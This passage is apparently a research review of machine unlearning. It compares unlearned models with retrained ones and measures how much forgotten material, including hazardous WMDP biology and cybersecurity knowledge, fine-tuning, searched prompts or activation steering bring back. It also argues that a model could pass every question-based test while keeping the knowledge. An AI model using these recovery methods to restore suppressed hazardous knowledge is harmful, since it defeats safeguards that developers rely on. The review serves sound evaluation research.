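Gradient ascent, NPO and the reversion method that trains on the model's predictions caused forgetting that was mostly limited to the phrasings used in training. A screen based on new phrasings rejected 77% to 87% of the candidates from these methods. Methods that work directly on the weights, including task-vector subtraction, extended the forgetting to new phrasings better but damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was meant to keep.

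Retraining noise was large, but it can't account for an average shortfall of 2.82 nats. Yang and Yeung retrained three times in one cell from each model family and compared the results fact by fact. In the median family, 90% of the differences were no larger than 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This 90th percentile ranged from 0.82 nats in the most consistent family to 2.92 in the Qwen models. With only three retrainings per family, these estimates are rough, but they show that a gap of half a nat on a single fact is within retraining noise.

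The original plan was to certify candidates with fixed thresholds. A candidate had to pass the screen on new phrasings, have an error of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to keep, and end up within 0.5 nats of the original model on other material after relearning the forget facts. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three criteria. This is weaker evidence against unlearning methods than it appears, because the retrained model met all three in only 1 of the 45 cells. It passed the screen in 43 cells, the test on facts to keep in 11, and the relearning test in 7.

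The problem was the thresholds. Even the original model, which had learned the facts to keep and unlearned nothing, met the 0.5 limit on those facts in only 4 cells, because models of this size don't memorise such facts that well from so little training. Without a retrained model to test the certificate on, anyone would have blamed the methods.

Yang and Yeung then set new limits for each family, based on how the reference models behaved and how much retraining varied. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. Of these, 29 were Qwen models, whose limits were loose because retraining varied so much. When the strictest family's tolerance was applied to every family, 4 candidates passed. In the 15 cells, the candidates chosen by the new rule were on average 0.80 nats from the retrained model on new phrasings, while those that best matched it on trained phrasings were 5.17 nats away.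 Yang and Yeung note that the 0.80 figure is partly a result of the rule itself, which selects for closeness on new phrasings. The 5.17-nat gap is more worrying, and it doesn't come from that selection.

An earlier version of their screen accepted all 820 candidates because its test was too weak to reject any. It compared the 4 forget facts with only 4 never-learned ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight facts into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value was 1 in 70. With up to 20 candidates per cell, the correction for multiple testing required a p-value of 1 in 400 or lower. With 16 never-learned facts, the test rejected 498 candidates. Of the 322 that remained, only 28% could be shown to lie within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level.

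Yang and Yeung argue informally, but have not proved, that no finite set of questions can settle whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one. Whatever questions the tester chooses, a model could respond to all of them as a retrained model would and still have the knowledge. They built two approximations of such a model. One passes any input that mentions a forgotten name to the pretrained model and everything else to the original. The screen detected it in 35 cells and missed it in 10. The other is the original model with a fixed penalty on the words of the forgotten answers. It passed their whole set of question-based tests in 12 cells, even though its knowledge was intact.

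The argument covers tests in which the tester can only question the model, has no retrained model for comparison, and makes no assumptions about how the developer produced the unlearned one. It doesn't settle what a tester could learn by inspecting the weights, knowing the training procedure, or choosing questions at random or in response to earlier answers. Developers don't normally build models to defeat a test, but the methods that made models forget only the phrasings used in training came close to doing this by accident.

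The made-up facts have an advantage over TOFU because a model can't work them out from anything else. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that even the retrained model had an error of only 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on new questions and answers it had never learned. It had been trained on 180 of TOFU's fictional authors, so it could predict much of the material about the other 20. Yang and Yeung's screen rejected every unlearned model on TOFU because it required forgotten answers to look completely unfamiliar, which they don't even in a retrained model. However, four isolated facts about nonsense names are very different from anything that people ask developers to delete.

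### Claiming unlearning without a retrained model

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use the term "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and to judge it by closeness to retraining. They ask anyone claiming unlearning to name a reference model, say how it was made, and report how far the unlearned model is from it on both the forgotten material and everything else. They would use another name, such as suppression or editing, for work that aims to stop a model from giving certain answers. That would include WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which has no forget set drawn from the training data and where success means lower accuracy on its questions.

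They also want tests of what a model learned to do from the forget set, not only of what it can repeat. Suppose a company trains a model on worked solutions to maths problems that it had no right to use, and the model gets better at maths in general. If the company then teaches the model to refuse those problems, the model will seem to have forgotten them. The relevant test is whether it does better on new problems than a model trained without the solutions. Poisoned data is similar, since the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour and doesn't care whether it can recite the poisoned examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning.

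In practice, nobody can train the reference for most large models. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers should then name the best available stand-in or make a different claim. As stand-ins, they suggest repeating only the fine-tuning, retraining a smaller model, or using a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set.

How well these substitutes stand in for a retrained model depends on the case. Repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set gives the right reference if the forget set was introduced during fine-tuning. A smaller model may memorise less, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to a larger one's. An early checkpoint has never seen the forget set, but it also lacks everything the model learned later, which is why going back to the pretrained model did so badly in Yang and Yeung's experiment. An early checkpoint could show roughly how unfamiliar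 the forgotten text should be to the unlearned model, but this estimate would be wrong if later documents covered the same material.

The comparison can also be estimated without a retrained model. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) estimates a p-value like TOFU's by comparing the unlearned model's scores with the original model's, on the forget set and on other data. It uses the comparison on other data to correct the one on the forget set. The estimates agreed closely with the p-values from retrained models, but that check was possible only where retrained models existed, so it is weak evidence about forget sets that were part of pretraining. Even a perfect estimate would depend on the number of questions, as TOFU's p-value does.

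## Does light fine-tuning bring back forgotten material, and does it do so in a retrained model?

The comparisons so far tested models just after unlearning. People often train a released model further, to teach it a new task or update it, and this sometimes brings back forgotten material. Researchers call this relearning, and it can happen even when the new training data contain nothing from the forget set.

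A forgotten answer that reappears was not necessarily still in the weights. The model may have learned it from the new data, or become better at working it out from material it was meant to keep. A retrained model could do the same, so a fair test gives both models the same further training and compares how much each improves on the forget set. The difference is the excess recovery:

excess recovery = (unlearned after − unlearned before) − (retrained after − retrained before).

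Suppose light fine-tuning raises an unlearned classifier's accuracy on the forgotten images from 50% to 98%, and a retrained classifier's from 50% to 51%. The gains are 48 points and 1 point, so the excess recovery is 47 points. If the retrained classifier had instead risen to 90%, the excess would be only 8 points, and most of the unlearned classifier's gain would be ordinary learning.

Excess recovery depends on how much scores change during further training, so it can miss a failure that was there from the start. An unlearned model that scores 98% both before and after that training has no positive excess recovery, but it has forgotten almost nothing. The tester therefore also has to compare the models at release.

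### Training only on what the model kept

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this test on image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then unlearned 500 of its 5,000 airplane images. They then fine-tuned both the unlearned model and a retrained model for ten passes over the retain set, at a tenth of the original learning rate. In the strictest version, neither model saw any forgotten images during fine-tuning.

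The result depends on which airplanes the model has to forget. A retrained model already recognises nearly all typical or randomly chosen airplanes, so there is little to regain. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore focused on atypical images, which a model usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them. The retrained model got slightly under half of these right.

Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to about the level of a retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then brought the unlearned models back up to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%, even in a longer run of 300 passes. All the models had trained on the same retained images, so the recovery can't have come from those images alone, and the unlearned models must have kept something from their original training.

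Siddiqui and colleagues tested ten baseline methods and singled out SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers (which push the model's internal representations of the images to be forgotten away from the original model's) as the most vulnerable. They also tried TAR, a method from language models that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and trains the model to resist it. It gave no extra protection when applied on top of other unlearning methods.

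A simple membership inference test did little to predict this. It was right 52.2% of the time on the retrained model, 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 55.0% on the circuit-breaker model. A stronger test such as U-LiRA might have found more.

The pattern also appeared when the forgotten images came from all ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. It was weaker on Imagenette, a set of larger photos taken from ImageNet. SCRUB's accuracy on the forgotten Imagenette images rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%, an excess recovery of 11.7 points. But SCRUB was already 18 points above the retrained model before the fine-tuning, so comparing the two models at release would have shown that unlearning had failed.

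The model relearned the forgotten images best when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned it on the retain set, which it had already trained on, and somewhat less well when they used test images instead. A company that keeps fine-tuning a released model on the remaining training data may therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning.

### Distance from the original weights

Two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to further training, because different weights can produce the same output. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore measured the Euclidean distance between each unlearned model's weights and the original's. Forgotten images generally came back most easily under the methods that had moved the weights least.

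They also mixed the weights of the two models in different proportions. If a weight is 2 in the original and 4 in the unlearned model, it is 3 in the halfway mixture. Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high in every mixture of them. SCRUB's model was linearly connected to the original, but accuracy collapsed between the original and the retrained model, even though both had started from the same random weights. Accuracy also collapsed between the original and the models produced by methods with some resistance to relearning.

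These observations led to three new methods. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Distance regularisation fine-tunes with a loss term that pushes the weights away from their original values. The third method tries to create a region of low accuracy between the original and unlearned models. It did so, but the weights didn't move far and it protected less against relearning than the other two methods, so distance predicted protection better than the low-accuracy region did.

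The table compares weight distortion with an older method, fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay. It gives accuracy on the forgotten airplanes before and after further training on the retain set, and test accuracy after that training.

| Unlearning method | Passes | Forgotten, before | Forgotten, after | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
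| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

After 100 passes, weight distortion leaves a gain of about 13 points, compared with nearly 50 for the most vulnerable methods and almost none for retraining. It also lowers accuracy on test images, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that the most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy. On Imagenette, distance regularisation had no excess recovery, but the model still scored 10 points higher than the retrained one on the forgotten images. It did not work on the larger ResNet-34 with settings carried over from ResNet-18.

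Moving the weights far from where they started doesn't in itself remove the memory. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way, but the network still computes exactly what it did before and would relearn just as fast. A large distance is more likely a sign that training has disturbed much of what the network stored. A method that maximised distance could therefore score well without removing the memory.

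A developer could avoid reusing the old weights through distillation, training a fresh network to reproduce the unlearned model's answers. The fresh network would learn only what those answers reveal, including any forgotten material that still appears in them.

Certified unlearning, by contrast, limits how much more fine-tuning can recover than it would in a retrained model, because an (ε, δ) bound between unlearned and retrained models still holds after both get the same further training. If δ is 0, ε is 0.1, and retrained models would average 51% accuracy on the forgotten images after fine-tuning, unlearned models can average at most 51% × e^0.1, or about 56%. At ε = 1 the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict accuracy at all. The guarantee applies only if the certificate uses ordinary retraining as its reference, and some certificates use a different one.

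### When the retrained model recovers too

In the airplane experiment, fine-tuning hardly changed the retrained model, so omitting that comparison would have made little difference. The comparison matters much more when a model has to forget a whole class.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to bring back a forgotten class without training on any images. They generated random lists of internal features and passed them through the classifier's last layer, which turns each list into a score for each class. For each remaining class, they kept the lists that the layer assigned to it most confidently as examples of that class. They relabelled the lists it assigned least confidently as the forgotten class, on the theory that these lie near the boundaries where traces of that class might remain. Then they trained only the last layer on these labelled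 lists and tested the model on real images.

On CIFAR-10, this fine-tuning raised the retrained model's accuracy on the class it had never trained on from 0 to 33% on average, and to 54% for one of the ten classes. Features that help to tell cats, dogs and horses apart, for example, also partly separate deer from all three, so a small change to the last layer is enough to use those features.

SCRUB's excess recovery is about zero, although its accuracy on the forgotten class also rose, from 0 to 33%. Without this control, that rise would have counted against it. The accuracy of Bad teacher, which Brimhall and colleagues also tested, rose from 1% to 96%, an excess of 62 points. The next table gives average excess recovery in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Dehghani and colleagues report for ResNet-18. DELETE and SalUn are two other approximate methods.

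| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad teacher | 62.4 | 50.4 | 1.4 |
| DELETE | 62.5 | 14.7 | −5.8 |
| SalUn | 39.8 | −11.0 | −16.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.5 | 27.3 | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | −0.7 | −13.3 | −1.6 |

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, all five methods look about as good as retraining or better. But Dehghani and colleagues also ran an earlier attack that uses five real images of the forgotten class. Under that attack, the retrained model reached only 4%, while the bad teacher method went from 3% to 86%. Bad teacher's excess recovery was therefore 79 points with the five real images, compared with 1 point under the other procedure. A low figure shows only that one kind of further training didn't bring the material back.

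Their own score combines the gain on the forgotten class with any loss of accuracy on the others. They subtract the retrained model's score for the same class, then report the class with the largest difference. This suits a worst-case audit, but the largest of ten differences will often be positive by chance. Plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has a worst-class difference of +0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, although on average it recovers slightly less than the retrained model does.

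Pictures of the features suggest why the methods differ. After unlearning with bad teacher, images of the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster, so the last layer only had to relabel it. After a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, the same images were scattered among other classes. Accuracy on the pictured class rose from 0 to 99.8% in the first model and from 0.1% to 11% in the second. Dehghani and colleagues note that recovering a class doesn't mean recovering the particular images the model trained on.

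### Facts that a model can work out

Retrained models also regain facts by inference. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Anna, works in, Lyon). A model of the graph represents each person, place and relation as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores a triple's plausibility from its three embeddings. If someone deletes the fact that Anna works in Lyon, the graph may still contain who employs her and where that employer is based.

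They deleted a tenth of the facts in FB15k-237, a standard graph with 14,541 entities, and trained each model further on retained facts and some new true ones. To test a deleted fact, they hid one end of it and had the model rank the possible answers. Each fact's score is 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so an answer ranked tenth scores 1/10. They then averaged the scores over the facts.

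Before any further training, the original model scored 0.273 on the deleted facts. The retrained model, which was trained without those facts, scored 0.221, only about a fifth lower. The next table shows how much further training raised the score for three unlearning methods with TransE, a common type of embedding. The retrained model's gain differs between rows because Fazel and colleagues tried 48 versions of the further training and report the worst one for each method.

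| Method | Unlearned model's gain | Retrained model's gain | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.0789 | 0.0351 | 0.0437 |
| ZeroFisher | 0.0933 | 0.0192 | 0.0741 |
| KAU | 0.0634 | 0.0419 | 0.0215 |

In the GraphDPO comparison, fine-tuning closed about 60% of the original gap between the retrained model and the original model. Without a retrained model, a tester would have attributed the whole gain of 0.0789 to GraphDPO, although 44% of it also occurs after exact unlearning. The remaining excess is still large, at 76% of the original gap for GraphDPO and 129% for ZeroFisher. Fazel and colleagues call this excess "leakage" and use "excess recovery" for a related percentage.

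They retrained twice more with different seeds to see how much the comparison depends on the choice of retrained model. In the GraphDPO test, the three retrained models gained between 0.034 and 0.042, which puts the excess between 0.037 and 0.045, so retraining noise changes the size of the excess but can't account for all of it.

The deleted facts come back because they share embeddings with other facts. To make "Anna works in Lyon" less plausible, an unlearning method moves the embeddings of Anna and Lyon, which also makes other facts about them less plausible. Further training on those other facts moves the embeddings back, and the deleted fact becomes plausible again. The retrained model's embeddings were never moved in this way, so further training has no such change to reverse.

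Fazel and colleagues designed KAU (Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning) to predict this repair and choose changes that will survive it. In a simplified version of their model, the share of a change that survives further training is

σ / (λ + σ),

where λ measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the facts in the further training, and σ is larger when that training is shorter. With σ = 1, a change in a direction where λ = 9 keeps only a tenth of its size, while one where λ = 0 survives completely. A method that looks only at the model as released has no reason to prefer the second direction, whereas KAU does.

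KAU roughly halved GraphDPO's excess recovery in this test, and reduced it by 46% to 82% across two graphs and three types of embedding. When Fazel and colleagues substituted other defences for KAU's forgetting step, most helped a little, but weight distortion, which had worked well on the airplane images, did not. This is further evidence that moving the weights is not enough if further training can still repair the damage in a way that restores the forgotten facts.

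### Sentences of the same form

Language models can recover forgotten text after training on unrelated text. One explanation, supported by an earlier benchmark called BLUR, was that the topic of the training text mattered most. In BLUR, text about Harry Potter brought back forgotten Harry Potter trivia best, followed by general text about wizards and then meaningless filler.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that these sets of text differed in size. BLUR trained for one pass over each, so the larger sets had more training steps. It also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery goes up and down during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used the highest recovery reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum"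 filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They then compared topic with sentence form on TOFU's fictional authors. A version of Llama-2 with seven billion weights had to forget ten of the 200 authors. The test was whether it could still give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain city on a certain date. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- Other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
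- Questions asking for the full names of other authors, which the model had not been told to forget.

They measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

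With all three unlearning methods tested, training on name questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names than training on other questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of training on the name questions recovered names, while training on the other questions recovered none. SCRUB stopped the model giving the names sooner than the other methods did, but training on the name questions then restored them completely.

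The questions about the same authors contain the forgotten names, so we might expect them to help more. The name questions about other authors contain no information about the forgotten ones, and nobody could guess a full name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from a date and place of birth. The names must therefore have survived in the weights. According to Fazel and colleagues, a retrained model in this study regained none of the facts, so almost all of the recovery would be excess.

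The likely explanation is that unlearning had taught the model not to answer questions of this form, and training on similar questions reversed that. Yoon, Hong and colleagues support this explanation by showing that the name questions changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have. To prevent this, they paraphrase the forget set in many forms before unlearning, so that the model can't simply learn to avoid one form. They report that this reduces relearning and does less damage to general performance.

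However, the two sets also differ in origin, since the questions about the same authors came from the forget set, which the model had just unlearned, and the name questions came from the retain set. Siddiqui's group found that retained images worked better for relearning than unseen ones, and something similar may have added to the effect of sentence form here.

### Why suppression comes before loss

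A toy example combines these explanations. Suppose a model's score for a forgotten item is a × b, where a is its memory of the item and b is a setting that also affects its scores for retained items. In the original model both are 1, so the score is 1. Retraining without the item gives a = 0 and b = 1. An unlearning method might instead leave a at 1 and reduce b to 0, which also gives a score of 0. Further training on retained items brings b back to 1, because good scores on those items require it. The unlearned model's score for the forgotten item then returns to 1, while the retrained model's stays at 0.

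In the experiments, b could stand for an entity's embedding, the last layer of a classifier, or the model's tendency to answer questions of a certain form. The example doesn't explain why fine-tuning would change b so much more easily than a.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this question in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each sequence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules. They trained the network on all six, then continued training it on sequences that used only three. The second stage resembles unlearning by fine-tuning on the retain set.

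The network soon stopped using the removed rules almost entirely. But when the start of a sequence used a removed rule, the network still represented it internally much as it would a permitted rule with the same meaning, and predicted the rest of the sequence just as well. It lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of movement in the weights. The training data consistently push the network away from producing the removed rules, and at a learning rate of η, this steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt after t steps. The network loses its understanding of those rules only through random variation between batches, because nothing in the data consistently pushes it to do so. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows as η√t. If the learning rate falls to a third, suppression should therefore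 take three times as long and the loss of understanding nine times as long. Their measurements at three learning rates fit this prediction.

They then trained the networks on all the rules again. Networks that had stopped using the removed rules but still encoded them relearned most of them faster than an untrained network learned them. The exception was the rules for the final round of replacements, which an untrained network learns in very few steps. The advantage shrank the longer the fine-tuning had lasted. By the end of fine-tuning, only the rules for the first symbol came back faster than an untrained network learned them, and the others took longer.

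This comparison comes from a single run, and an untrained network is a weaker control than a retrained one. A network trained from the start on only the permitted rules would already know how the language is built, so it might also learn the missing rules quickly. The result therefore doesn't measure excess recovery over a retrained network. It does suggest that the same amount of suppression can hide very different amounts of retained knowledge, depending on how long the fine-tuning lasted.

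A network trained on English and French behaved similarly. After further training on English alone, it stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but for a while longer it could still distinguish real French sentences from shuffled ones. If French returned to the training data while the network could still do this, it recovered French at once. Once it had lost that ability, it relearned French much less readily.

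In the artificial language, strong enough weight decay made the network lose what it had learned about the removed rules sooner, while pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented this. The airplane experiment fits this pattern, since less forgotten material could be recovered after 100 passes of fine-tuning with weight decay than after 30. But on the hardware that Siddiqui and colleagues used, 100 passes of unlearning took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as the three hours spent training the original model.

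## What does recovery by fine-tuning show when there is no retrained model?

To measure excess recovery, a tester has to give a retrained model the same further training. Siddiqui and colleagues had a retrained model for their airplane images, but one usually doesn't exist for what a language model learned in pretraining. If a forgotten fact comes back after fine-tuning, researchers then need another way to rule out that the model learned it from the fine-tuning data or inferred it.

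### Facts that can't be guessed from one another

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tries to use facts that a retrained model could not guess. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If a model is supposed to have forgotten both dates, a tester can fine-tune it on the Pac-Man date and then ask about the king. If the model answers many questions like this correctly, the information was probably still in its weights, because the fine-tuning is unlikely to have supplied it.

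Their definition of removal requires more than a low test score. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had said so. If unlearning has removed the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero, so knowing the weights does not help predict the answer. Retraining without any text that reveals the date would satisfy this definition, but so would an untrained network. The definition therefore covers only the removal of a fact, not whether the model otherwise resembles a retrained one.

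The experiments used four sets of facts:

- *Years* contains the dates of major events in the twentieth century.
- *MMLU* is a standard exam in school and professional subjects. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into categories with little in common.
- *WMDP-Deduped* contains biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Removing questions that resembled each other left 785 of 3,260.
- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them.

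They unlearned each set in Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. They did this twice, holding out different facts each time. Unlearning used plain sentences, while fine-tuning and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning was meant to undo any general tendency to avoid answering such questions, which would expose facts that remained in the model but no longer appeared in its answers.

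They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on retained material), and training on random wrong answers. For the main results, they limited unlearning strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%.

For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning restored at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the held-out questions, whichever unlearning method was used. The original model had gone through the same fine-tuning, so any general improvement at multiple-choice questions would have raised its score too. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, which is no better than guessing, fine-tuning brought back most of the held-out dates.

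The 88% is a ratio of accuracies, and those accuracies include correct guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a ratio of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 70%. Random guessing would score 25%, which is a ratio of 31%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model in this example regained about 83% of the original model's accuracy.

The invented birthdays gave a different result. The ratio stayed below 35%, close to what guessing would give, after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the facts by fine-tuning, could make unlearning look more reliable than it is for pretraining data. However, this is only one dataset. Yoon, Hong and colleagues recovered facts about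 TOFU's fictional authors after unlearning, even though the model had also learned those facts through fine-tuning.

An earlier version of the birthday experiment had shown recovery with all three methods. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and a few names did appear more than once with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger corrected this, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

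### What the held-out facts can establish

A high score on the held-out facts is evidence that the information was still in the weights, as long as the fine-tuning facts don't help a model guess the others. A low score is weaker evidence that it was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not expose the rest.

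They checked that the test could find facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts were untouched. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still got 82% of similar birthdays right. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays then raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

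They also checked that the birthdays were independent by fine-tuning a model that had never learned any of them. It scored 31.2% on the held-out questions, against 25% for guessing. This was the best result from several settings, and the sampling error could be as large as 5.5 points, so the fine-tuning taught it little or nothing about the other birthdays.

No such check was possible for the pretraining facts, because Llama 3 had already learned about all of these subjects. The independence of these facts is a judgement based on how Deeb and Roger selected and filtered the questions. That judgement seems safest for dates but is less certain for MMLU, where a model may be able to reason out an answer.

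Even for dates, the result doesn't show where the surviving information came from. A model that knows General Franco died in November 1975 could work out when Juan Carlos became king, even if it had never been trained on a text about the coronation. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to restatements of the facts and never identified the pretraining documents that contained those facts. Their result therefore shows that the model still had enough information to answer, but not that the influence of a particular forget set survived.

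### When the test teaches the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this kind of evidence. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had never trained on anything about these authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly.

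The authors are invented and unrelated, so learning about one should not help the model answer questions about another. The questions must have had something else in common. Perhaps the right answers tended to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones, and the model learned to pick answers on that basis. In an unlearned model, a tester could easily mistake such a gain for recovered knowledge.

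Prompts can also supply information. One test searches automatically for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer questions about the forgotten material. With this string added to each question, a model got nearly 55% of WMDP's biology questions right. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits and that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

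However, the search used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how the string could contain the answers to more than a thousand others. To support their hypothesis, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on all the test answers, then used seven questions to find a string that worked on it. The same string raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy, which had not trained on the answers, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have given the copy some of the answers, or just made it better at choosing among options.

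They propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. They ask researchers to report how much information a test could have supplied and to measure leakage in several question formats. They also recommend checking whether the model can still reproduce training text from a very short prompt. If it can, unlearning has failed, though a negative result would be inconclusive.

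The held-out design partly meets the principle about added information, because the tester never trains the model on the facts in the test. But the Phi-1.5 experiment also tested held-out facts about different people, and the score still rose. Holding facts out is therefore not enough without also fine-tuning a model that never learned them, as Deeb and Roger did for the birthdays.

Leakage between questions is still unlikely to explain their main result. In the example with an original score of 80%, fine-tuning on 628 questions would have to raise the accuracy of a model that lacks the knowledge from 25% to 70% on the other questions. Feng and colleagues also cite a result from Łucki and colleagues, who found that an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. Leakage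 can't easily explain this result either, because five examples can't contain the answers to some 400 more questions.

### Right answers without the knowledge

The held-out design does less to meet the principle about use, because Deeb and Roger tested only multiple-choice answers. Such questions can be scored by the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, or by comparing the probabilities of the answers' full wording. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored unlearned models to about their original accuracy under letter scoring, but that accuracy did not recover in the same way under full-wording scoring, especially after NPO.

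With the automatically found prompts, accuracy was also much higher when the model chose a letter (53.9%) than when it had to write out its answer (26.3%). Guessing may explain part of the gap, since a guess picks the right letter a quarter of the time but seldom produces the right words.

Even the ranking of methods can depend on the answer format. In tests of how short a prompt could bring out a right answer, RMU and NPO both reduced success on multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write the answer, RMU still reduced success, but NPO raised it above the original model's. Models also relearned from fewer examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who fine-tunes on a different format could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

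A small study posted on an AI safety forum examined the reasoning given with recovered answers. The researcher took published versions of a Llama 3 model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and altered their internal activity to bring the knowledge back. Scores rose by more than 20 points for the versions unlearned with RMU and a variant of it. But of the sampled answers that had become correct, only 40% and 47% came with an explanation that supported them. In the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen letter, made no sense or gave no support.

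The researcher also looked at questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, and only 63% and 60% of those answers had a sound explanation. Unlearning seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain anything, so we can't conclude that more than half of the recovery was false. If we take 63% and 60% as the most we could expect, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the recovered answers look genuine. The samples were small, so this is a rough estimate.

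In the same study, a model unlearned with gradient difference gained 28 points on the biology questions after fine-tuning on unrelated material. It also gained 30 points on MMLU, where it had previously scored no better than guessing. Fine-tuning had restored the model's general ability, so the biology score alone would have been misleading.

### Models trained without the subject

A model that never trained on the subject would better indicate how much fine-tuning can teach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came closest to such a control at a large scale. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. One model trained on all the data. For the others, they filtered out documents about biology that someone might misuse, then repeated a little of the remaining data to reach the same number of tokens.

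The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialised text. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which allowed some back in, so only 4.96% were removed there. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

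They used WMDP's biology questions to measure what the models knew. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so a model using only this shortcut would appear to have recovered over 70% of the score of an original model that gets 64%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

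A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues illustrates the same problem. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, hoping that training on these papers would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

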